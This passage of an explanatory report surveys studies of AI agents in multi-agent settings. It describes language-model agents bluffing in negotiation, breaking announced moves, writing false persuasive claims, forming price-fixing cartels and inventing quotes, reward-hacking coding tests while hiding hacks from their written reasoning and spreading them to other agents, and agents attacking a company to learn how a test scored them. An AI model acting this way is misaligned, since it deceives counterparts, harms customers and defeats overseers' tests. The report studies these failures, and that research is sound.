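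In this prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects alone earns 4 and its partner earns 0. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. When two naive learners played each other, each ended with 1.00. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the naive learner 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until the shaper was defecting almost all the time.

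This is worse for the victim than the extortion that Press and Dyson described, in which the victim never gets less than the payoff for mutual defection. In this game, that would limit the extorter to about 3.67 a round. The naive learner here could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting, so cooperating was against its interests. The shaper had exploited the way it learned. The naive learner could have learned to defect, since others with the same settings did so against each other.

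The result held when the naive learner began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. It weakened when the prompt showed the payoffs in a table, with the shaper earning 3.50 and its partner 0.53. Giving a naive learner a count of the outcomes within each episode did not help it in the prisoner's dilemma, so extra information doesn't explain the shaper's success. The naive learner lost 0.99 points a round in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which a player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random.

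These results all come from games with two possible moves, in which the players couldn't talk. Shaping also works only if the victim keeps learning from its dealings with the shaper. Many deployed language models don't update during use, although their developers may later train them on records of their conversations. A model that never updates can't be shaped this way, but another agent can still train against it, as the small Qwen model did against GPT-OSS.

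Garcia Segura and colleagues also used ShapeLLM to help both players. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled on hunting hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper in the pair, both players hunted stag and earned 3.96. The shaper's own reward was highest when both players did well, so its skill also benefited its partner.

They got a similar result in the prisoner's dilemma by raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and leaving its partner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then taught its naive partner to cooperate, and the partner earned 2.86 instead of 0.10. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that giving the shaper the sum of both players' rewards, a more obvious way to make it considerate, moves the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. Under that reward, the shaper earns 4 by cooperating with a defector and only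 2 by defecting back, so it has no reason to retaliate in any single round.

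## Bargaining, lying and collusion under a profit reward

When an agent haggles over a price, its task is to get more from the other side. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $50 for a lamp that cost the seller $30. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain $20, which economists call the surplus. At a price of $32, the buyer gets $18 of the surplus and the seller gets $2. Once they have agreed to trade, the buyer can gain more only at the seller's expense. In Trust-and-Split, by contrast, the players could raise their total by giving the coins to whoever valued them more.

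### A buyer trained on its own share

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to buy goods from another copy of the same model. A "verifiable" reward is one that a program can calculate from the outcome, without a person or another model judging it. When a deal was possible, the buyer's reward for reaching one was

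(B − P)/(B − C),

where B is the most the buyer may pay, P is the agreed price and C is the seller's cost. Buying the lamp for $32 would earn 18/20, or 0.9. Ending without a deal earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1. The seller's gain appears nowhere in the formula.

Only the buyer learned. The software rejected any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's slips. Training used 802 products from a set of real Amazon listings, and the buyer went through four phases:

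1. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open far below its budget. The untrained model had opened close to it.
2. From round 12 to round 20, its offers were so low that the seller kept walking away.
3. From round 20 to round 30, it raised its opening offers a little, and the number of deals recovered.
4. From round 30 to round 60, it lowered its opening offers again but argued for longer, and about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

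In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then wrote, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted $30. The claim was false, since the buyer could have paid another $26. Many people would count this as normal haggling, closer to a poker bluff than to fraud.

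The table gives results for 128 products that the buyer had not seen in training.

| Buyer | Negotiations ending in a deal | Buyer's share of the surplus in those deals | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 92.0% | 84% | 16% |
| Same model, untrained | 73.4% | 24% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 91.8% | 44% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91.2% | 37% | 63% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their trained buyer won more than twice the reward and surplus of frontier-scale models. In this test it won only about 1.9 times as much as GPT-5.4, the best of the others. The claim does hold in a harder test with GPT-5.4 as the seller, where the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41 and GPT-5.4 as a buyer earned 0.18.

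In the harder test, however, the trained buyer reached a deal only 75% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. These figures imply that the seller kept about 0.34 of the possible surplus on average, rather than the 0.73 it kept against GPT-5.4. The seller's loss of about 0.39 was larger than the buyer's gain of 0.23 because more negotiations broke down.

Liu and colleagues also had the seller plead desperately for a higher price. The trained buyer still took 70% of the surplus, and GPT-5.4 took 42%. The paper describes the general-purpose models as showing "artificial empathy" and treats it as a weakness. A seller can fake desperation, so a buyer that gave in to every plea would be easy to exploit. But the reward is the same when the desperation is real, and the trained buyer's behaviour is then close to the low offer to the stranded traveller, which is unfair by Wertheimer's standard.

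### Creating value and taking it

Most contracts cover more than price. A seller may care little about a delivery date that matters a lot to the buyer, so trading an earlier delivery for a higher price can help both. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters to act as sellers, negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. The reward was the contract's value to the seller, from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal, with small penalties for badly formatted messages and long negotiations.

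Each seller then negotiated 1,152 times with two models it had not encountered in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how training changed the value of a deal to each side, counting only negotiations in which both the trained and untrained sellers reached a deal. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model.

| Seller's parameters | Learning rate | Change for the seller | Change for the buyer | Change in total |
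|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | Standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion | Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion | Tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion | Ten times | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

All six sellers had the same reward. The first gained by finding better contracts, without taking anything from the buyer, while the last took its whole gain from the buyer. The 31-billion-parameter seller took about nine-tenths of its gain from the buyer at the standard rate and about half at the tripled rate. A point of extra value earns the same reward as a point taken from the buyer, so the reward can't determine which the seller will learn to pursue. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between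 them.

The seller trained at ten times the standard rate also did much better against GPT-5.6 Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. Its training partners had all been GPT models, so it may have learned their particular weaknesses. In negotiations that ended without a deal, it kept making counter-offers that conceded nothing. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that a policy optimized hard enough exploits the opponents it trains against, even when a program calculates the reward exactly.

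There is still a good reason to train agents to bargain, because friendliness can make an assistant a poor representative, as Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model as a buyer in a simulated marketplace. Before training, its first offer averaged 95.6% of the most it was allowed to pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed its price limit or budget. After training, its first offer averaged 36.1% of the limit, and it almost never revealed either.

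The reward again measured only the user's side. In the marketplace, the buyer's and seller's shares of the surplus add up to 1 in any deal that both can afford. The buyer's average score rose from 0.174 to 0.838, and any part of that gain that didn't come from making more deals came out of the sellers' share.

In two other games, the agents divide items that they value differently, and the reward formula includes a standard of fairness. Hua and colleagues look for divisions in which neither agent would prefer the other's share and neither could gain without the other losing. They take the best of these for the user as a reference point and make the reward rise most steeply there. If the reference point is 0.6 of the highest possible score, an agent that reaches it earns a reward of about 0.54, and one that reaches 0.8 earns about 0.82. The reference point makes easy and hard negotiations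 more comparable, but it gives the agent no reason to stop at a fair division.

Another of the six games involved haggling over second-hand goods. The untrained buyer mentioned market prices in 3.7% of its messages, and a later version did so in 29.6%. The game supplied no information about comparable prices, so the model had made up some of these claims. The increase came when the model learned to imitate example negotiations, before training on the reward began. The reward depended only on the outcome, so it did not penalize false statements. Hua and colleagues treat the invented prices as a limitation of the trained model.

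### Announcements that agents don't keep

A lie is easier to identify when an agent announces one action and then takes another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move.

One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each earns 3 points if everyone orders a cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one. The payoffs imply that a diner who switches to the expensive meal gains 3.8 points, while the other four lose 1.2 points each, or 4.8 in total. The game is a social dilemma like the prisoner's dilemma, but the loss is spread over four people.

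The models broke their word much more often in some games than in others. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma but only 15.3% in a game where the group's earnings are limited by the member who works least. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9% across the games, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the model's private plan had already described the deviation in more than 90% of cases. However, a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision, as Shi and colleagues also caution.

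False announcements don't always do harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, five Llama agents announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones almost every time and earned 2.99 points each. GPT agents contradicted their announcements about as often, but they ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00. Honesty doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT agents, both usually announced cheap meals in the first round but ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced expensive meals. Their trust ratings for each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned only 2 points each.

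The lies did the most damage in groups where one agent acted as if it believed them. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while each Claude agent averaged 2.62. Among four GPT agents, it averaged 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. The Llama agent tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered expensive meals anyway. The gap lasted for all ten rounds. Letting the Llama agent announce last, after hearing the others, made its results worse.

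Shi and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its own outcome but did not train it on the games, so the experiment shows how already trained models behave when given a selfish goal. The instructions for the private plan asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often agents would lie in ordinary use, but they show that an agent which trusts announcements can lose badly to agents that don't do what they announced.

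### Competing for an audience

Training for popularity can also increase the number of false claims in a model's writing. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to produce messages like the winners. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

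The table gives the results of the second version. The first column of numbers shows how often the trained model's message beat the untrained model's, where 50% would be a tie. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims, and El and Zou had people check its accuracy.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
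|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The models did this even though El and Zou had instructed them to be truthful. Training also increased populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

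El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Some other figures in their abstract pair a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another, so the table's like-for-like results are a better guide. Llama's false posts became less common, so competition for attention doesn't always make a model less truthful.

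The false claims also can't explain most of the models' success. Llama's win rate in sales contests was about 6 percentage points above an even split, but the share of its pitches that were false rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, these pitches would have accounted for only a small part of the gain. A penalty for false claims might therefore reduce a seller's sales only slightly, provided that a checker can detect them. People also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains were not limited to simulated readers.

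The people harmed are customers who buy the wrong product, readers who believe a false report and honest competitors who lose sales. El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, in which competitors feel pressure to copy whatever wins. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because the models learned from readers' choices among the models' own messages, not by responding to rivals that were also learning.

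### When cooperation is a cartel

Dishonesty between competitors can help everyone else. In the market version of the shared-resource game, for example, two selfish firms sell 4 units each, but only 3 each if they form a cartel.

| Total sold | Price | Sellers' profits | Buyers' surplus | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

The agreement leaves buyers 14 points worse off. They pay 2 more for each of the six units they still buy, which transfers 12 to the sellers, and they lose another 2 because they no longer buy the other two units. The sellers gain the 12 but lose 8 in profit on the units they no longer sell, for a net gain of 4. Buyers and sellers together are therefore 10 points worse off.

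Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high without making an agreement. As in the fishing game, patience and the threat of retaliation can sustain it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on controlling collusion between language models, summarises work by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and others in which pricing programs, each learning independently by Q-learning, could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. How stable these prices were depended on when the programs moved and what they could observe.

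This is the opposite of the drift towards defection in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, but the two results are compatible. Sandholm and Crites' Q-learners also did better when they remembered more rounds and explored for longer. A program that can see its rival's last price can learn that undercutting leads to a price war, but without that information it has nothing to respond to. Naive training therefore doesn't reliably prevent collusion or produce cooperation when we want it.

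These simulations are open to several objections. A Q-learner starts with no knowledge of business and learns by trying prices, including bad ones. A real shop may not be able to afford that many mistakes, and its demand and costs change while the program learns. New sellers can enter the market and undercut a high price, and competitors may use different software or see each other's prices late. The simulations show that independent programs can learn to collude, but not how often they do so in shops.

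Some of these objections have become weaker. *Institutional AI* cites research that found pricing programs in wide use on major platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, so programs often respond to each other's prices there. Language models also start with extensive knowledge of business, so they don't need to learn from scratch that a price war is costly. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) extended the study of collusion from simple learners to these models.

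Agents can collude on things other than price. *Institutional AI* describes experiments from 2024 in which language models ran firms that sold several products and remembered earlier rounds. The models could divide the market by specialising in different products, even though they couldn't send each other messages. The paper also cites Affonso (2026), in which a platform and its sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited biases in customers' shopping agents. Customers lost money although nobody had agreed to anything, which is a problem for competition law because it usually looks for an agreement.

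### Price-fixing by vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has made collusion easier to observe. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, managing stock and prices and negotiating with suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Another version, the Arena, puts several of these businesses in the same place and lets the models email each other, trade and send money. TechFeed reports that the models know their competitors are AI systems but not which ones.

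In a July 2026 contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The cut reduced Sol's profit from 65 to 64 cents a bottle, which it could make up by selling about 1.6% more bottles if customers choose the cheapest machine.

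Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports $11,182 for Opus 5, but TechFeed attributes that result to the version in which a model runs its business alone.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements, including minimum prices and a division of products between the machines.

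Earlier and later models have differed in how readily they collude:

- Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena, as Futurism reported.
- Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models, and it no longer showed their other deceptive practices, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*.
- Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, as Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies.

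The improvement in Opus 4.8 suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour, but the results for Fable 5 suggest that it can return in a later model. These results come from small numbers of simulated runs, and a model may behave differently with real customers. As in Shi and colleagues' games, the profit goal came from the instructions rather than from training on the simulation's profits. *Andon Labs*, an outside summary of Anthropic's account of the tests, describes instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. A company might word its agent's profit target more gently, but it would still be asking for the same result.

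A cartel can be what a company's owners hoped for, but it is still a specification failure if the designer also answers to a legislature that has banned price-fixing. The harm to customers doesn't show up in any of the sellers' balances. A test that measured only whether the vending agents kept their promises would count Sol's price cut as a failure, although each of Sol's customers paid a cent less than the agreed price.

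Adding the sellers' profits together makes the problem worse, because two agents trained on the sum would learn to sell 6 units rather than 8. Ng and colleagues' refineries, which were buyers, similarly pushed the price of pollution permits to zero when rewarded for joint profit. If the sum also included the buyers' surplus, welfare would be highest at 12 units, where the price and the sellers' profits are both zero, but no firm would choose that reward for its own agents. Competition law lets sellers pursue their own profits but forbids them to cooperate on prices, which in this market serves the public better than having them maximize their joint profit.

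Whether cooperation among agents is good or bad therefore depends on how it affects those whose interests are not counted. Restraint between two fishing fleets helps both and may harm nobody else, but with the same restraint between two firms, customers lose more than the firms gain.

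## Gaming a measure through other agents

The racing boat that circled in a lagoon scored points without finishing the race, and no other agent helped it. When several agents share an environment, the others can widen the gap between an agent's score and the intended goal. They may push a measure past the point where it tracks the goal, supply it with false evidence, or pass on a trick for raising it.

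### Five ways a measure can fail

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) sorted these failures into five kinds. In his models, each agent has a goal and optimises a metric that stands in for it. A failure occurs when an agent that could have done well acts against its own interests because of what other agents do, even if no agent intends harm.

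Manheim argues that such failures are hard to avoid because agents can only work from simplified models of each other. Even without betting, Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals for two players and roughly a thousand times as many for three. Players also have to work out what each bet reveals and whether it is a bluff. Markets are even more complicated, so trading programs often treat other traders as random noise.

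In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. This can happen even when they all want the same thing. In Manheim's threshold model, each agent i controls a quantity xᵢ, and its metric is simply xᵢ. All the agents share the goal G, where

G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T.

The metric is a good guide as long as the total is at most the threshold T. Suppose there are four agents, with a = 10 and T = 14.

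| Each agent's xᵢ | Total | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | −6 |

When every agent is at 3, any one of them could raise the goal to 23 by moving to 4 alone. If all four move, the goal drops to −6, while each agent's metric reaches its highest value so far. The agents can't see each other's quantities, so they get no warning of the drop.

Replacing the metric with the goal itself might not prevent the first crash, because an agent that expected the others to stay at 3 would still move to 4. It would learn from the crash, but that helps only if the system recovers. In Manheim's example, fishing fleets in several regions each see only their local fish, and once the total catch is too high, the whole population collapses and recovers very slowly.

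Coordination failure occurs when agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Suppose two laboratories want to cure the same disease, and a fund divides its money between them according to the effort they put into their applications. If each spends one week in ten on its application, each gets half the money. If each spends five weeks, each still gets half but has only five weeks left for research instead of nine.

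In adversarial optimisation, an opponent looks for cases where the victim's metric is misleading. For example, some trading programs buy whatever is rising. A trader can buy enough of a share to start a rise, wait for the programs to push the price up further, and then sell to them. The ring attack on the Go program KataGo is another example.

In input spoofing, the opponent fakes the evidence. A trader might place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept, so that other programs react to demand that doesn't exist. Manheim groups this with filtering, which requires no false evidence. A shop that discourages unhappy customers from leaving reviews will have a misleading average rating even if every review is honest.

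The last kind is goal co-option, in which the opponent controls a computer system that the victim runs on or relies on. The opponent can then rewrite the victim's reward, alter its output or change the data it learns from. A spammer with access to a spam filter's training data could relabel some spam as ordinary mail, and the filter would learn to let it through.

Under Manheim's definition, only the victim fails when there is an opponent. The trader who started the rise made money, so nothing went wrong from the trader's point of view. Manheim also sets aside systems that don't try to serve social preferences such as fairness, calling these "more basic failures of system design". His classification therefore helps explain the weaknesses in step 2 of the four-step argument and the poor models of other agents in step 4, but it doesn't cover the missing penalty for others' losses in step 3.

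The classification also leaves out some victims. The stranded traveller who sold her phone cheaply, for example, was not misled by a faulty metric.

### Manipulating the people another agent learns from

When a reward is too hard to write down, a designer can use reward learning, in which an assistant infers what a person values from what that person says or does. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) point out that this lets an agent change a rival assistant's behaviour by manipulating the person the rival learns from.

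They illustrate this with a game about two types of vaccine. There are two teams, each with one person and one AI assistant. A person's reward is

θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type and θ is the weight that the person puts on type 1. The assistant has the same reward as its person but doesn't know θ. Each person states a preferred type, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each.

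Suppose the person on the first team has a weight of 0.9 and the person on the second has a weight of 0.1.

| Vaccines made | Worth to team 1 | Worth to team 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of type 1 | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 of each type | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In a game between two teams, each with a person and an assistant, the first assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The second team's person does best by giving in and withholding honest feedback, so the second assistant never learns what its person wants. In Manheim's terms, the threat filters the evidence that reaches the second assistant. The first team gains 31 points and the second loses 41. The first assistant is pursuing exactly what its own person values, but its reward leaves out the other team's loss.

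Ward and colleagues propose that assistants should assume people want similar things. In this game, it is enough to assume that the two weights differ by less than 1/18. If the two people then prefer different types, one weight is above 1/2 and the other is below, so each person puts a weight of less than 5/9 on their preferred type. Ninety vaccines of that type are therefore worth less than 90 × 5/9 = 50 to either person, and both are better off with 50 of each.

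This gives the first assistant a reason to let the other person speak. If it knows only that its own person prefers type 1, and all weights on type 1 from 1/2 to 1 are equally likely, 90 vaccines of type 1 are worth 67.5 on average. If it assumes the two people have similar values and then hears that the other person prefers type 2, it learns that making 50 of each would be better. It would not have learned this if it had made a threat.

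The assumption may be false, as it is for the weights 0.9 and 0.1. Even when it is true, an assistant that has learned all it can about its own reward has nothing more to gain from listening. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this point in a comment on an informal summary by Ward (2022), and asked whether the proposal was a temporary solution at best. Ward replied that it might help to keep the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by treating people's preferences as changing over time. He added that he wasn't sure he endorsed the proposal.

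The summary also describes a wider harm. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on what the person values, an observer learns nothing about the person's values from their behaviour. The observer has a similar problem if it can't tell whether anyone is manipulating the person, so even the possibility of manipulation can make honest feedback less useful.

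The vaccine game is a worked example, and no agents were trained on it. It shows that the incentive can exist, but not how often trained agents would act on it.

### How reward hacking spreads between coding agents

Agents can also pass on a way of gaming a measure without trying to manipulate anyone. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University reported an example in September 2026 in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on programming-contest problems. The reward depended mainly on automated tests that a program could pass without solving the problem.

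Before this training, the models had read synthetic documents that described the weaknesses and presented exploiting them as misconduct. All four models learned to exploit them anyway. In their written reasoning, the two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks, and the Llama and Gemma models hid nearly all of theirs.

Hu and colleagues then used two of the four models, a Qwen and a Gemma, as sources and tested whether fourteen target models that had not gone through this training would copy them. They showed each target three, five or ten programs that a source had written for other problems, with a note that the programs had passed the team's tests, and then had it write a program for a new problem. They counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check. The researchers inspected 400 of these programs by hand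 and confirmed that all were hacks.

The table shows the share of the targets' programs that were hacks after they had seen ten examples.

| Target | Qwen source | Gemma source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
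| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The other six targets, all open models, stayed at or below 0.6% with either source. The Qwen source probably had more influence because its output looked more like code a team would normally reuse.

A low hacking rate doesn't prove that a model is unwilling to cheat. It may have failed to recognise the exploit, or it may cheat under other conditions. Llama 3.3 copied no hacks from the Qwen source's programs. But when that source wrote plans for it and revised them after failures, Llama produced a hack on 40.9% of the problems within sixteen attempts. GPT-5.5 also changed its behaviour when it received error reports. After seeing ten of the Qwen source's programs, it went on to produce a hack on 24.9% of the problems where its first attempt had failed.

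Control experiments help identify the cause. No target's hacking rate rose above 2.1% when the source had read the documents but had no reinforcement learning on the weak tests, or had the reinforcement learning but not the documents. Targets also produced almost no hacks when an ordinary model wrote their plans, so seeing another model's work was not enough to make them cheat. But the source didn't need to have learned hacking through reward. The researchers also instructed a Gemma model without this training to use the exploit and encourage others to adopt it. Hacks made up a similar share of its passing programs as they did of the trained Gemma source's, and they spread to the targets at similar rates.

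### When a hack outlives its source

In another experiment, each model learned from programs by the model before it, in a chain of six, and only the first saw the original source's work. Whether hacks spread along such a chain depends on how many of the passing programs are hacks. Suppose each model sees k programs, and a small fraction x of them are hacks. The chance of seeing a hack is then about kx. If θ₁ is the probability that a model produces a hack after seeing exactly one, and u₀ is its probability of passing the tests when it has seen none, the fraction of hacks among the programs it passes on is about

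(kθ₁/u₀) · x.

Hacks that start out rare become more common if the factor kθ₁/u₀ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For example, let k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.12. On hard problems, where u₀ = 0.4, the factor is 1.5, so a share of 2% grows to about 3% and then 4.5%. On easier problems, where u₀ = 0.8, the factor is 0.75 and the hacks disappear. The model's tendency to cheat is the same in both cases, but it writes more genuine solutions on the easier problems, and these dilute the hacks.

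For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.40 (confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked programs contained comments justifying the exploit, and a factor below 1 when they did not. The comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain. After ten examples from the last model in one chain, 87.1% of Qwen3-235B's programs were hacks, compared with 15.6% after ten examples from the Gemma model that started the chain.

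A program only had to pass the weak tests to reach the next model, so the tests determined which programs that model could imitate. No attacker wrote these comments, and the models in the chain had no further training.

Hacking also affected which agents got work. Several models that assigned problems to a team chose the source more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model, because they saw the source's record of passing tests. This takes work away from honest agents, a loss that the source's reward doesn't include.

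The researchers tried two forms of code review. Asking models to check their own programs reduced hacking in every model tested, but most still produced some hacks. Separate reviewing models blocked most of the hacks, and several let through almost none. But the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when told that a program had passed the tests.

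An imperfect reviewer can stop the spread. Review multiplies the factor by the reviewer's acceptance rate for hacks, divided by its acceptance rate for other passing programs. With a factor of 3.40, the reviewer has to accept hacks less than about 29% as often as other passing programs to stop the spread.

These results cover Python contest problems and three known exploits that the researchers deliberately taught the sources about. They are good evidence that gaming can spread between agents, but weak evidence of how often it does in ordinary software teams.

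Agents' interest in a measure can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them.

### Teams less aligned than their members

Agents without a bad example to copy can still behave worse in a team than alone. In April 2026, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams built from the same model. They used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour:

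- Ten tasks asked for a consultant's proposal, in situations based on actions by US federal agencies against companies. Another model graded each proposal for business value and for ethics, using a rubric adapted from the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.
- One task was to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible. False stories tended to get more views, and the ethics score fell as the recommender chose more of them.
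- One task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score fell with each missed case.

The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
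|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

In one consultancy task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans and noted that poorer customers and some minority communities paid the most in fees and refinancing. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer products instead, scoring 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents suggested focusing on postcodes with low household incomes and preparing documents to defend the policy to regulators, and it scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

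Single agents refused more often than teams, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in their ethics scores on the consultancy tasks. The automatic grader and human raters both scored the teams lower. The human raters judged 74 proposals and gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

Shen and colleagues offer two explanations, based on reading the agents' messages. One is that a manager splits the task into parts, and the agents tend to neglect anything the manager leaves out of a part. One agent was asked only for financial projections, so it supplied them without considering who would pay. Each part is in effect a narrower task specification with its own omissions. In the news task, 30 of the 50 single-agent runs combined a language model with fixed safeguards against misinformation, whereas 37 of the 50 team runs relied on a language model alone.

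The other explanation is poor coordination. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the agents they worked with ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Having a reviewer may make the other agents less careful if each assumes that another agent is checking.

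The researchers didn't test these plausible explanations, for instance by giving every agent the whole task. They varied size, roles and lines of communication across 90 teams and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure. It depended more on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 also scored poorly on ethics when it worked alone. Both Claude models in the table date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

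### Is the reward or the system to blame?

One can object that these are failures of system design and that we can learn little about rewards from them. The objection fits the team experiment well, because the single agents and the teams used the same trained model and had the same business goal, so the reward used in training can't explain the difference between them. A manager that passed on the ethical requirements with every subtask might reduce that difference. Better computer security is likewise the obvious defence against goal co-option.

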